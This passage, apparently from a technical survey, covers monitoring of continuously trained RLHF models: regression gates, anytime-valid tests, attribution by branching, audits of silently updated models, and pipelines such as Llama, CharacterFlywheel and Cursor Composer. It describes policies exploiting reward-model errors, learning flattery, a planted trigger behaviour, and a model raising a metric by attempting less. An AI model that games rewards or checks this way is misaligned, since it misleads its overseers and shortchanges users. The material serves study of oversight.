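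A held-out reward model, never used in training, provides a second score to compare with the training reward. If the training reward keeps rising while the held-out score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training reward model's mistakes. The held-out model needs its own labels, including some new ones over time, or it will go out of date like any frozen reward model. If its labels come from the same raters as the training labels, it will also share their biases. Asghari and colleagues did not use a held-out reward model.

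To return to an earlier point in training, a developer needs a snapshot of the policy, the reward model, the moving-average reference and the optimiser's running averages. If the developer restores the policy but keeps the current reward model, training will reintroduce the same fault. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system with a snapshot for every update, a ledger that nobody can rewrite and exact rollback, but the system updates a set of safety rules around a model, not the model's weights.

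Without separate rounds, the easiest thing to lose is the point at which someone decides whether to continue training. Training in rounds stops after each round until someone starts the next, whereas a continuous run goes on until someone stops it. A developer can restore the decision point by having the program pause for approval after a set number of updates, or once the policy has moved a set distance from the last snapshot that a person reviewed. A pause doesn't guarantee a good decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update despite its testers' doubts.

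### How small losses pass a gate

An automatic gate compares each new checkpoint with the last one and blocks the new one if its score has fallen too far. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor checks updates to its coding model for regressions this way and can release one as often as every five hours.

A hypothetical gate blocks any checkpoint that scores more than 0.5 points below the previous one on a 100-point test. If each checkpoint loses 0.05 points, every one passes. At one checkpoint every five hours, the model loses 7.2 points over the 144 checkpoints in 30 days.

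Tightening the gate won't solve this, because the loss at each step is smaller than the noise. Suppose the test has 10,000 questions, and on 2% of them one of two neighbouring checkpoints is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about 0.14 points, nearly three times the loss of 0.05 points. The test would need about 320,000 questions for that loss to equal two standard errors.

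Comparing each checkpoint with a frozen early model makes the decline visible. The total decline reaches 0.5 points after ten checkpoints, or about two days, although noise could trigger the alarm earlier or later. After a month it reaches 7.2 points, too much to mistake for noise. But the starting model alone is a poor baseline if training has improved the policy. A model that gains 10 points and then loses 7 still beats its starting point by 3, so the developer should also compare it with strong snapshots from the middle of the run.

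*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests measuring how often two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request, such as answering or refusing:

D = P( g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) )

where g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x. If D is 0.5% at every update, the total change after 144 updates could be anywhere from zero to 72%, depending on whether later changes undo earlier ones. Only a direct comparison of the first and last versions can tell. The statistic also misses a change in what an answer says if the model still answers.

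Averages can hide a sudden loss too. If 1% of the questions concern medication doses and accuracy on them drops from 90% to 50%, the overall score falls by only 0.4 points and the checkpoint passes. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) propose separate tests and release gates for each risk category. In an exploratory study of several model versions, they found that targeted tests could reveal regressions that did not show up in overall scores.

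Slow drift has happened in models trained in rounds. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but this didn't seem alarming at the time, and no evaluation score fell. The habit became obvious only over several releases. Round boundaries gave OpenAI frozen models to compare, but OpenAI still had to work out which behavior to measure.

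### Testing again and again

Frequent checks of a model produce false alarms, while reusing the same test questions can let a bad model pass.

An ordinary significance test with a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst chooses the sample size in advance and looks at the data once. If the analyst keeps looking and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate can more than double with 10,000 observations, and a false alarm is certain if the number of observations is unlimited (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015, *Always Valid Inference*).

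Their solution is a p-value that remains valid whenever the analyst stops. If nothing has changed, then for any stopping time T and threshold s,

P( p_T ≤ s ) ≤ s

One way to get such a p-value is to compare how well the data fit a range of possible changes with how well they fit no change:

Λ_n = ∫ [ f_θ(data) / f_0(data) ] dH(θ)

Here f_θ is the probability of the first n observations if the change has size θ, f_0 is their probability if there is no change, and H weights the possible sizes. The test raises an alarm when Λ_n reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. If nothing has changed, Λ_n has an average of 1 at every n, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test can stop early when the change is large, but at any given sample size it is less likely to detect a real change than an ordinary test designed for that size.

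Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapted this idea to compare a changed language model with a fixed baseline. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the two models behave differently. For each prompt, a program scores both responses for some behaviour, such as toxicity, and the gambler's money is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

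where b and b′ are the scores of the baseline and the changed model, φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how to bet, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If the change is within that tolerance, the factor averages no more than 1. The chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is again at most 5%.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With ε set to zero, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The test needs a program that can score the behaviour, and it isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only one phrase triggers.

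Continuous training needs a tolerance above zero because the model is certain to change somewhat. The proof handles one batch of prompts at a time, so the guarantee should hold even if the model changes between batches, provided every version stays within the tolerance and the prompts are new. With 144 checkpoints a month, running a separate 5% test on each one instead would produce about seven false alarms a month.

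However, one long test can be slow to detect drift that starts late. With ε = 0.0038, one of the values Richter and colleagues used, the gambler's £1 shrinks to about 2p after 1,000 prompts without a useful bet. If the model then starts to drift, the gambler has to win back the loss before the alarm can sound. Restarting the test makes detection faster but adds another chance of a false alarm.

None of this prevents false passes, because a test with too little data may miss a real loss. A stricter gate would release a checkpoint only when a confidence interval, also valid at any stopping time, rules out a loss above the limit.

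Reusing the questions causes a different kind of false pass. Suppose a harmful update has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the developer adjusts a setting and tries again after each failure. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 52% after seven and 90% after 22. With a fixed set of questions, each result also shows the developer which adjustments suit those questions, so the model can end up fitted to the test without having trained on it.

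*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) limits how much each result reveals about the held-out data, which the developer can access only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developer submits a measurement, such as the average score of a new policy, and Thresholdout compares its value on the training data with its value on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they agree; otherwise, Thresholdout returns the held-out value with random noise added.

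Most answers therefore reveal only one bit about the held-out set. The number of measurements the algorithm can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that turn out to be overfitted grows no faster than the square of that size. The guarantee assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, but a live product's users change over time. Thresholdout also doesn't help when the judge is biased. If the judge favors flattery, a flattering policy would score well on both the training and the held-out prompts, and Thresholdout would report that the two scores agree.

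No published RLHF pipeline appears to report using either an always-valid test or a reusable holdout. Asghari and colleagues use the conventional safeguard of choosing settings and checkpoints on 1,000 prompts and computing the final results on another 1,000. This works for one experiment, but a run that never ends has no final evaluation. Always-valid tests are already used commercially. A platform for website experiments, with thousands of clients, launched the method of Johari and colleagues in January 2015, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes a similar system at Adobe.

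Live products have a steady supply of new prompts, which are the simplest protection against overfitting to old ones. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of prompts and a fresh one. The persistent set makes scores comparable from month to month, and the fresh set can show whether those scores still reflect performance on new prompts.

### Finding the cause of a new behaviour

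Suppose a chatbot becomes noticeably more flattering between its 60th and 80th snapshots. The labels, the reward model and the policy all changed during that time, and each influenced the others.

Good logs can narrow the search for what caused a drift. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage that personality scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same task. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt. This is convincing evidence that the reward started the habit. But OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data together, so we can't tell from the outcome how much each step contributed.

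To test a suspected cause, the developer can replay the log with one batch of labels removed and everything after it unchanged. But the later data also depended on that batch. Suppose the batch trained the policy to criticise business plans more often. Raters then saw more pairs with one critical and one flattering response, and their choices reinforced the criticism. A replay without the original batch still includes those later pairs, so the batch seems to have made little difference. If the developer instead returns to the snapshot before the batch and collects new responses from a policy trained without it, that policy may never produce enough criticism for raters to reward.

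*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that replay can't recover the true effect in general, even if it covers every possible future. In a simple problem with two options and two steps, replay can make an observation look harmful when it actually helped. Replay nearly matches the true effect when the learning rate is small enough and the policy never comes close to ruling out either option.

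Logs can be enough if the model affects future data only through the responses it chooses. This condition holds when prompts come from a fixed list and raters judge only the text in front of them. An analyst could then reweight the logged data by how likely the altered policy would have been to produce it. Over a long run, though, these weights would multiply across thousands of responses and become as unstable as the importance weights discussed earlier. The condition fails in a live product if users change what they ask because of earlier answers.

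Branching is therefore the most informative experiment. The developer restores snapshot 60 and runs several versions of what came next.

| Branch from snapshot 60 | What it would mean if flattery rises again |
|---|---|
| Repeat with a new random seed | The original rise was not a fluke |
| Leave out the suspected labels | Those labels were not necessary |
| Leave out the same number of random labels | Having fewer labels does not prevent the rise |
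| Stop updating the reward model | The reward model at snapshot 60 was already enough to cause it |
| Use the reward model from snapshot 80, without further updates | That reward model can cause it in the earlier policy |

Nautiyal's experiment shows why the random-label comparison and repeated runs are necessary. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, rewarding it for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the specially rewarded responses reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three random seeds. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference.

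Methods that need less compute, which estimate each response's influence from its gradient, did much worse. Ranking training steps by gradient size, with no information about the planted behaviour, did at least as well as the best targeted method on two of three seeds. Results for individual responses varied from seed to seed. The behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses under identical settings, so a developer who ran each branch once could easily blame the wrong cause.

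The planted behaviour also had a small, known source. Nautiyal cites research that found sycophancy throughout a preference dataset, in which case there may be no small group of labels to remove.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the feedback problem by tracing influence only within a round, while the data stay fixed. The most harmful records had inaccurate advantage estimates, and filtering out harmful records improved training, including in RLHF. In continuous training, the equivalent of a round is one batch, which is too short to explain a habit that took hundreds of batches to form.

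A drawback of branching is that it requires new labels, because each branch's policy writes responses that nobody has judged. Hired raters can supply them, but if the labels come from a product's users, the developer can't return those users to the state they were in a month ago.

### Testing released models that keep changing

Outside auditors have less information, because they usually see only a model's name and its responses. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about four fifths as much as before, so the audit's original estimate of the bias was out of date.

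New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year. A model that changes every five hours would go through about 1,750 versions in that time. Facchini recommends recording which model version produced each response and repeating audits when the model changes rather than on fixed dates. With continuous training, repeating audits this way requires a threshold for how much change triggers one, because otherwise every update would.

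Several methods can detect that a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes, found by checking the token probabilities returned by 189 services every hour for more than four months. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the question as whether the model's parameters are exactly the same as before. Continuous training always changes the parameters, so an auditor needs to know how much the model's behaviour has changed.

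Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that none of nine major providers let outsiders verify that the model they were using was the one described in its safety evaluation. Such verification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Each checkpoint of a continuously trained model could have its own hash, so that an auditor could at least tell which checkpoint a test result describes.

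Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different changes. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a safety filter would require a logged disclosure. Their thresholds are only illustrative. For continuous training, the choice of baseline matters as much as the threshold, because a drift rule that compares consecutive versions would miss the same 7.2-point decline as the gate. They also warn that a provider could optimise for the test prompts while the model drifts elsewhere, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set.

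## Deployed pipelines that train in rounds

The developers of the Llama models and of Meta's social chatbots avoided many of these monitoring problems by training in rounds and freezing the model at the end of each one. They carried labels and example responses from round to round but restarted the policy from early weights. Several recent open-weight models instead go once through a sequence of different training stages.

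### The first assistants, 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, set the pattern for later pipelines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to score higher on the reward model, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original fine-tuned model.

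Ranking nine responses to a prompt gives 36 comparisons for little more work than a few separate choices. But these comparisons overlap so much that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when OpenAI shuffled comparisons from different prompts together. OpenAI instead kept all the comparisons for a prompt in one training example.

InstructGPT's second and third steps, reward modelling and PPO, can repeat, with people labelling the newest policy's responses each time. In practice, InstructGPT was close to a single round, because most of the comparisons used responses from models that had only been through the first step, supervised fine-tuning. PPO generated new responses throughout training, but people judged few responses from PPO-trained models.

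Anthropic ran true rounds in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers a new 52-billion-parameter assistant roughly every week for about five weeks. The workers chatted with it and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The researchers mixed these choices with all their earlier data, trained new reward models on the result, and used those reward models to train new policies. Every policy started from the same model, which had learned to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a helpful assistant.

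Bai and colleagues call their training in rounds "iterated online RLHF", but they trained a new model each time instead of continuing with the old one, so the training was periodic. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also uses "online RLHF" for repeated rounds, which it describes as effective but expensive and time-consuming.

The five weeks produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. At that pace, a system that updated after every 64 labels, as in the simulated comparison of periodic and continuous training, would have updated about every two and a half hours.

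To measure the benefit of newer data, the researchers trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among responses from the original model, the weekly models, and an intermediate system that wrote several responses and kept the highest-scoring one. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This shows that labels on better responses are more useful for training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because the second policy's data also included the intermediate system's responses.

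Training reduces variety, so the researchers also gave the crowdworkers several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They explain that a small change to the policy changes the average reward in proportion to its size, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size because it starts at its minimum of zero.

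The exact optimum from the first section also gives the slope of the line. When β is large, the optimal policy has

gain in reward ≈ v/β and KL ≈ v/(2β²), so gain ≈ √(2v · KL)

where v is the variance of the reward across the starting policy's responses. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence. For two equally common responses whose rewards differ by one point, v is 0.25, and the optimum at β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.11. The formula predicts a gain of 0.24, and the true gain is 0.23. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the formula is exact at any distance, which may help to explain why the line continued for so long.

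This relation concerns the reward model's score, which did not match the crowdworkers' preferences as training went on. To study the mismatch without buying more labels, the researchers split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and tested them with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model scored the policy higher than the test reward model did. Larger reward models were more robust.

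The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Its strength was 0.001 and the divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty lowered the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have left it out.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta used the same approach with far more labels. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators delivered a total of about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new version, it collected labels on the latest model's responses to keep the reward model up to date.

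In the first four versions, Meta used rejection sampling. The latest model generated several responses to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned a model on the one that a reward model scored highest. These responses came from the current model only at the start of a round, since fine-tuning then changed the model. After the fourth version, Meta added PPO, which samples from the policy as it changes. A PPO run for the largest model took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours, which was much shorter than the week between batches of labels.

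Each version started again from the base model, but this did not prevent forgetting. The third version learned only from the second version's responses and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Restarting from the base model doesn't help with a skill that is missing from the new training examples. Meta then included the best responses from all earlier versions in the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures.

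*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds. In each one, Meta did the following:

1. Annotators talked with several models and compared responses from two of them. They could also edit the better response to improve it further.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far, leaving out pairs of similar quality.
3. The best recent model wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model chose one.
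4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these responses and other examples.
5. It then applied DPO, using mainly the latest batches of human comparisons.
6. It averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

Using all the labels for the reward model but mainly recent ones for DPO fits the experiments in earlier sections.

The policy did not learn from new samples of its own during a round. Meta tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The experiments in which online training performed better mostly compared it with DPO on a fixed dataset, whereas Meta replaced its DPO data every round with comparisons of its best recent models' responses. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict.

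### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes rounds in a live product in more detail. Its models play the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions in about 15 months and released the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. The team aimed to increase engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much those people used them (depth).

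For each version, the team collected recent conversations, had annotators compare responses, and retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. It then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, applied a small amount of DPO for urgent safety and style fixes, and trained the model with reinforcement learning. The reference policy was a moving average, so it changed during a round, even though the next version started from Llama 3.1 again.

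The paper also shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date in a real product. The table gives the percentage of annotators' choices about existing conversations that each reward model predicted correctly. Each column is a batch of labels from late 2024.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
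| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model's accuracy fell 15 points within a month. When the annotators themselves chatted with the characters, it fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. New labels restored the accuracy without reducing it on older batches. Users' requests and the product's features were also changing, so the policy's drift may explain only part of the drop.

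Prompts can go out of date too, because in a chat the prompt includes the earlier conversation, some of which the model wrote. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model to write the final response in a conversation. One copy trained on conversations with the latest version of the model, and the other on conversations with older versions. In a test on real users, the copy trained on recent conversations increased depth of engagement by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% relative to the other. Sampling fresh responses to an old list of prompts therefore misses part of the benefit of recent data.

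A model can also pick up bad habits from recent conversations. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text the reward model scored, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attribute to the policy imitating earlier turns in the conversation. A habit can therefore persist from one round to the next even if the weights start afresh and the reward does not depend on it.

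Version 12 was a case of over-optimisation. The reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. Successful versions had win rates of 50% to 65% on user prompts. With real users, breadth of engagement hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and aims for a win rate of about 60%, with a limit of 65%. The limit is only a rule of thumb, because it is based on one clear failure in eight releases.

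The researchers also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, but used these models only to help choose fine-tuning examples. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, so a policy trained directly on that signal could learn to flatter.

Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting because problems usually faded within a few versions, but people made at least some of the corrections. For example, after emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, the team changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. Seven of the eight public releases beat the version in use at the time, but these tests did not compare the last version directly with the first. Higher engagement also does not show that the characters were better for their users.

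### Stages instead of rounds

Developers of newer open-weight models often collect new responses without collecting new human feedback. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI that goes through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning once each. For DPO, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters generated the chosen responses and one with 0.6 billion generated the rejected ones, following Geng and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, programs checked answers in maths, coding and instruction following, while a Qwen model scored open-ended chat.

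The reinforcement-learning stage was asynchronous. Generating responses took so long that the machines training the 32-billion-parameter model spent 75% of their time waiting, even though the developers assigned 20 groups of machines to generation and only eight to training. Improvements to the system, including replacing the model's weights in the middle of responses, cut a run for the smaller model from 15 days to six.

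The developers removed the KL penalty and report that this did not cause over-optimisation. But the larger model's results suggest that reinforcement learning somewhat reduced its chat quality. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 69.1% after fine-tuning to 78.6% after DPO, then fell to 74.2% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and to 69.1% after 2,300. Over those 2,300 steps, its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 34.4% to 68.1%. The smaller model's chat score rose slightly during reinforcement learning, so the decline is not inevitable.

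NVIDIA has changed where human feedback comes in training several times within its Nemotron family. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, then RLHF. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the family, adds that the system generates responses and trains asynchronously. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a separate stage for software engineering, because those tasks take much longer to attempt, and RLHF again comes last.

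By October 2026, NVIDIA had merged the two kinds of training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single stage in which each response goes either to a program that checks it or to a reward model, and the policy learns from both. NVIDIA also replaced some of the training data used for its previous large model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with more recent collections, so new data arrive between model releases as they do between rounds. The reward model can be older than the policy. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes RLHF for a smaller model using the reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra.

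*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each specialist goes through fine-tuning and then GRPO with reward models suited to its area. DeepSeek then trains a single model to imitate all of them.

The table compares these pipelines. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Pipeline | Source of labels | Rounds or stages | Are responses fresh within a round or stage? | Is the reward model updated? | Reference policy |
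|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Close to one round | Yes, in PPO | Only if the steps repeat | Fine-tuned model |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers | About weekly for five weeks | Yes, in PPO | Retrained each round | Starting policy |
| Llama 2 | Annotators, in weekly batches | Five versions | Once per round, then throughout once PPO was added | Yes, as new batches arrived | Original policy, in PPO |
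| Llama 3 | Annotators | Six rounds | No, sampled before training | Retrained each round on all labels | By DPO's usual rule, that round's fine-tuned model |
| CharacterFlywheel | Annotators, with some user signals | 15 versions in about 15 months | Yes, in reinforcement learning | Retrained on all labels so far | Moving average |
| Olmo 3 Think | Other models and programs | Three stages, once each | No in DPO, yes in reinforcement learning | No, the judge is a fixed model | None in reinforcement learning |
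| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Programs and reward models | Stages that vary by model | Yes, nearly, with asynchronous training | Sometimes reused from an earlier model | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Reward models for each area | Separate specialists, then one merged model | Yes | – | The specialists, during merging |

In all of these pipelines except Llama 3's, the policy learns from responses it generates during training. None of them is known to update the reward model with new human labels while the policy trains.

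The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic describe models from 2022, and the experiment by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind was a simulation, not a description of how Google trains Gemini. Neither these papers nor the open-weight models show how often the three companies now collect human feedback, whether they update reward models during a run, or which reference policies they use.

### Why developers keep rounds

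People need time to label responses, and developers use that time to improve the instructions and the data. As Llama 3 improved, Meta gave annotators more complex prompts aimed at the model's remaining weaknesses. After early rounds produced too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, Meta filtered or rebalanced the training examples.

Checking whether new labels have helped can require more labelling. In one experiment by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged every pair. Measured against a single annotator's choices, one reward model's accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training on the new labels, so collecting only one label per pair would have shown no improvement. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

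Safety tests and product tests also set a minimum time between releases. For CharacterFlywheel, a new version had to pass automated checks and withstand testers' attempts to provoke unsafe responses before deployment. The team then compared it with the current version for a week, typically giving each to 10% of users. Cursor can release an update every five hours, which is too often to test each version for a week.

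Fixed stages make training easier for outsiders to repeat. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the post-training of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, using its published scripts and nearly identical commands. This was possible because each stage had a defined starting model and dataset. Nobody could repeat a run in the same way if it depended on what thousands of users asked and preferred in a particular week.

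However, saving a model only at the end of each stage can hide what happened in between. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses checkpoints from throughout Olmo 3's training to look for signs of power-seeking. A behaviour might increase early in reinforcement learning and disappear by the end, and comparing only the first and last models would miss it.

Combining specialists is a newer reason to separate training into stages. DeepSeek does this by on-policy distillation, in which the combined model writes a response and learns to make its probabilities more like a specialist's. It minimises

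KL(π ‖ π_teacher)

where π is the combined model and π_teacher is the specialist. This has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF, with the specialist as the reference policy and no reward. Because the combined model writes the responses, the specialist can correct the mistakes it actually makes, rather than only showing it good examples.

Specialists may disagree about the same prompt. If the combined model gives two of them equal weight, its best policy is proportional to the geometric mean of their probabilities. For example, if there are only two possible answers, and one specialist gives the first answer 90% of the time and the other gives it 50% of the time, the combined model should give it 75% of the time.

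Developers can train the specialists in parallel, test each one separately, and replace a weak one without retraining the others. They then freeze the specialists so that the combined model has a fixed target. If the specialists kept learning from new feedback, that target would keep changing, and a fault in one specialist could spread to the combined model before anyone had tested for it.

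## Deployed systems that learn from live users

The best-documented products that learn from their users within hours are two systems from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models. Tab suggests the next change as a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor trains both on records of what users do instead of raters' labels.

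### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts the next change whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. If the editor shows the prediction, the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025.

Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the system has to know when to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter. In 2022, an outside programmer found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. It showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, using a reward that in simplified form is

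- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion only above that threshold. The same method works for any threshold τ, with a reward of 1 − τ for acceptance and −τ for rejection. Users accept or reject suggestions, but the developer decides how to weigh those responses, and here one acceptance offsets three rejections. Cursor's actual reward also accounted for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

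Cursor trains Tab by policy gradient, using the user's reaction directly as the reward, without a reward model. After each update, it deploys the new model and collects reactions to it before taking the next step. Deployment and collection together took 1.5 to 2 hours. This corresponds to a synchronisation interval of s = 1, but updates are hours apart, compared with seconds or minutes in the laboratory systems. At the average rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive during each step, although many of them produce no visible suggestion.

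The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was mostly in fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 over the same amount of typing, and users would still accept about 30 but reject only about 49 instead of 70.

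Tab gets a reward of zero when it makes no suggestion, whether or not the user would have welcomed one. If it almost stops making suggestions in some unusual programming language, it will also collect little of the evidence that could show it was too cautious.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how an open-source team rebuilt the method. Their modified editor plugin reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or does nothing for ten seconds. Each request gets only one response, which rules out GRPO, so the team used PPO without a value model.

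The team had too few real users to test the system, so a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 on 1,000 test examples, passing the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This shows that the training code works, but it is weak evidence about learning from live feedback, because the AI judge scored every completion, whereas real users can get distracted or switch editors.

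### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's tasks are longer and users' reactions are harder to interpret. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor extended the approach to it in March 2026, under the name "real-time RL". Each cycle has five stages:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens from these sessions and turn the responses into rewards.
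3. The training system calculates an adjustment to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of automated tests, including CursorBench, the company's own coding benchmark.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. User feedback is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch, and Cursor expected older data to add to the difficulty and make over-optimisation more likely. The tests at stage four catch sudden damage, though tests like these can miss gradual losses, as an earlier section explained.

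Cursor compared a version trained this way with the existing Composer 1.5 on live users. The new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures without sample sizes or margins of error.

The first figure can also mislead because a model can raise it by attempting less. Suppose Composer makes 60 easy edits and 40 risky ones, and users keep 95% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones. Users then keep 77% overall. If Composer stops attempting half of the risky edits, the share rises to 84%, even though Composer completes fewer tasks. Tab's results are easier to interpret because Cursor published the change in the number of suggestions alongside the acceptance rate.

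Live feedback accounts for only part of Composer's training. Cursor built Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model as before, and used more computation for post-training than for pretraining the base model. Most reinforcement learning for coding models takes place in simulated environments, which can reproduce the user's computer fairly well but can't reproduce the user's behavior as accurately.

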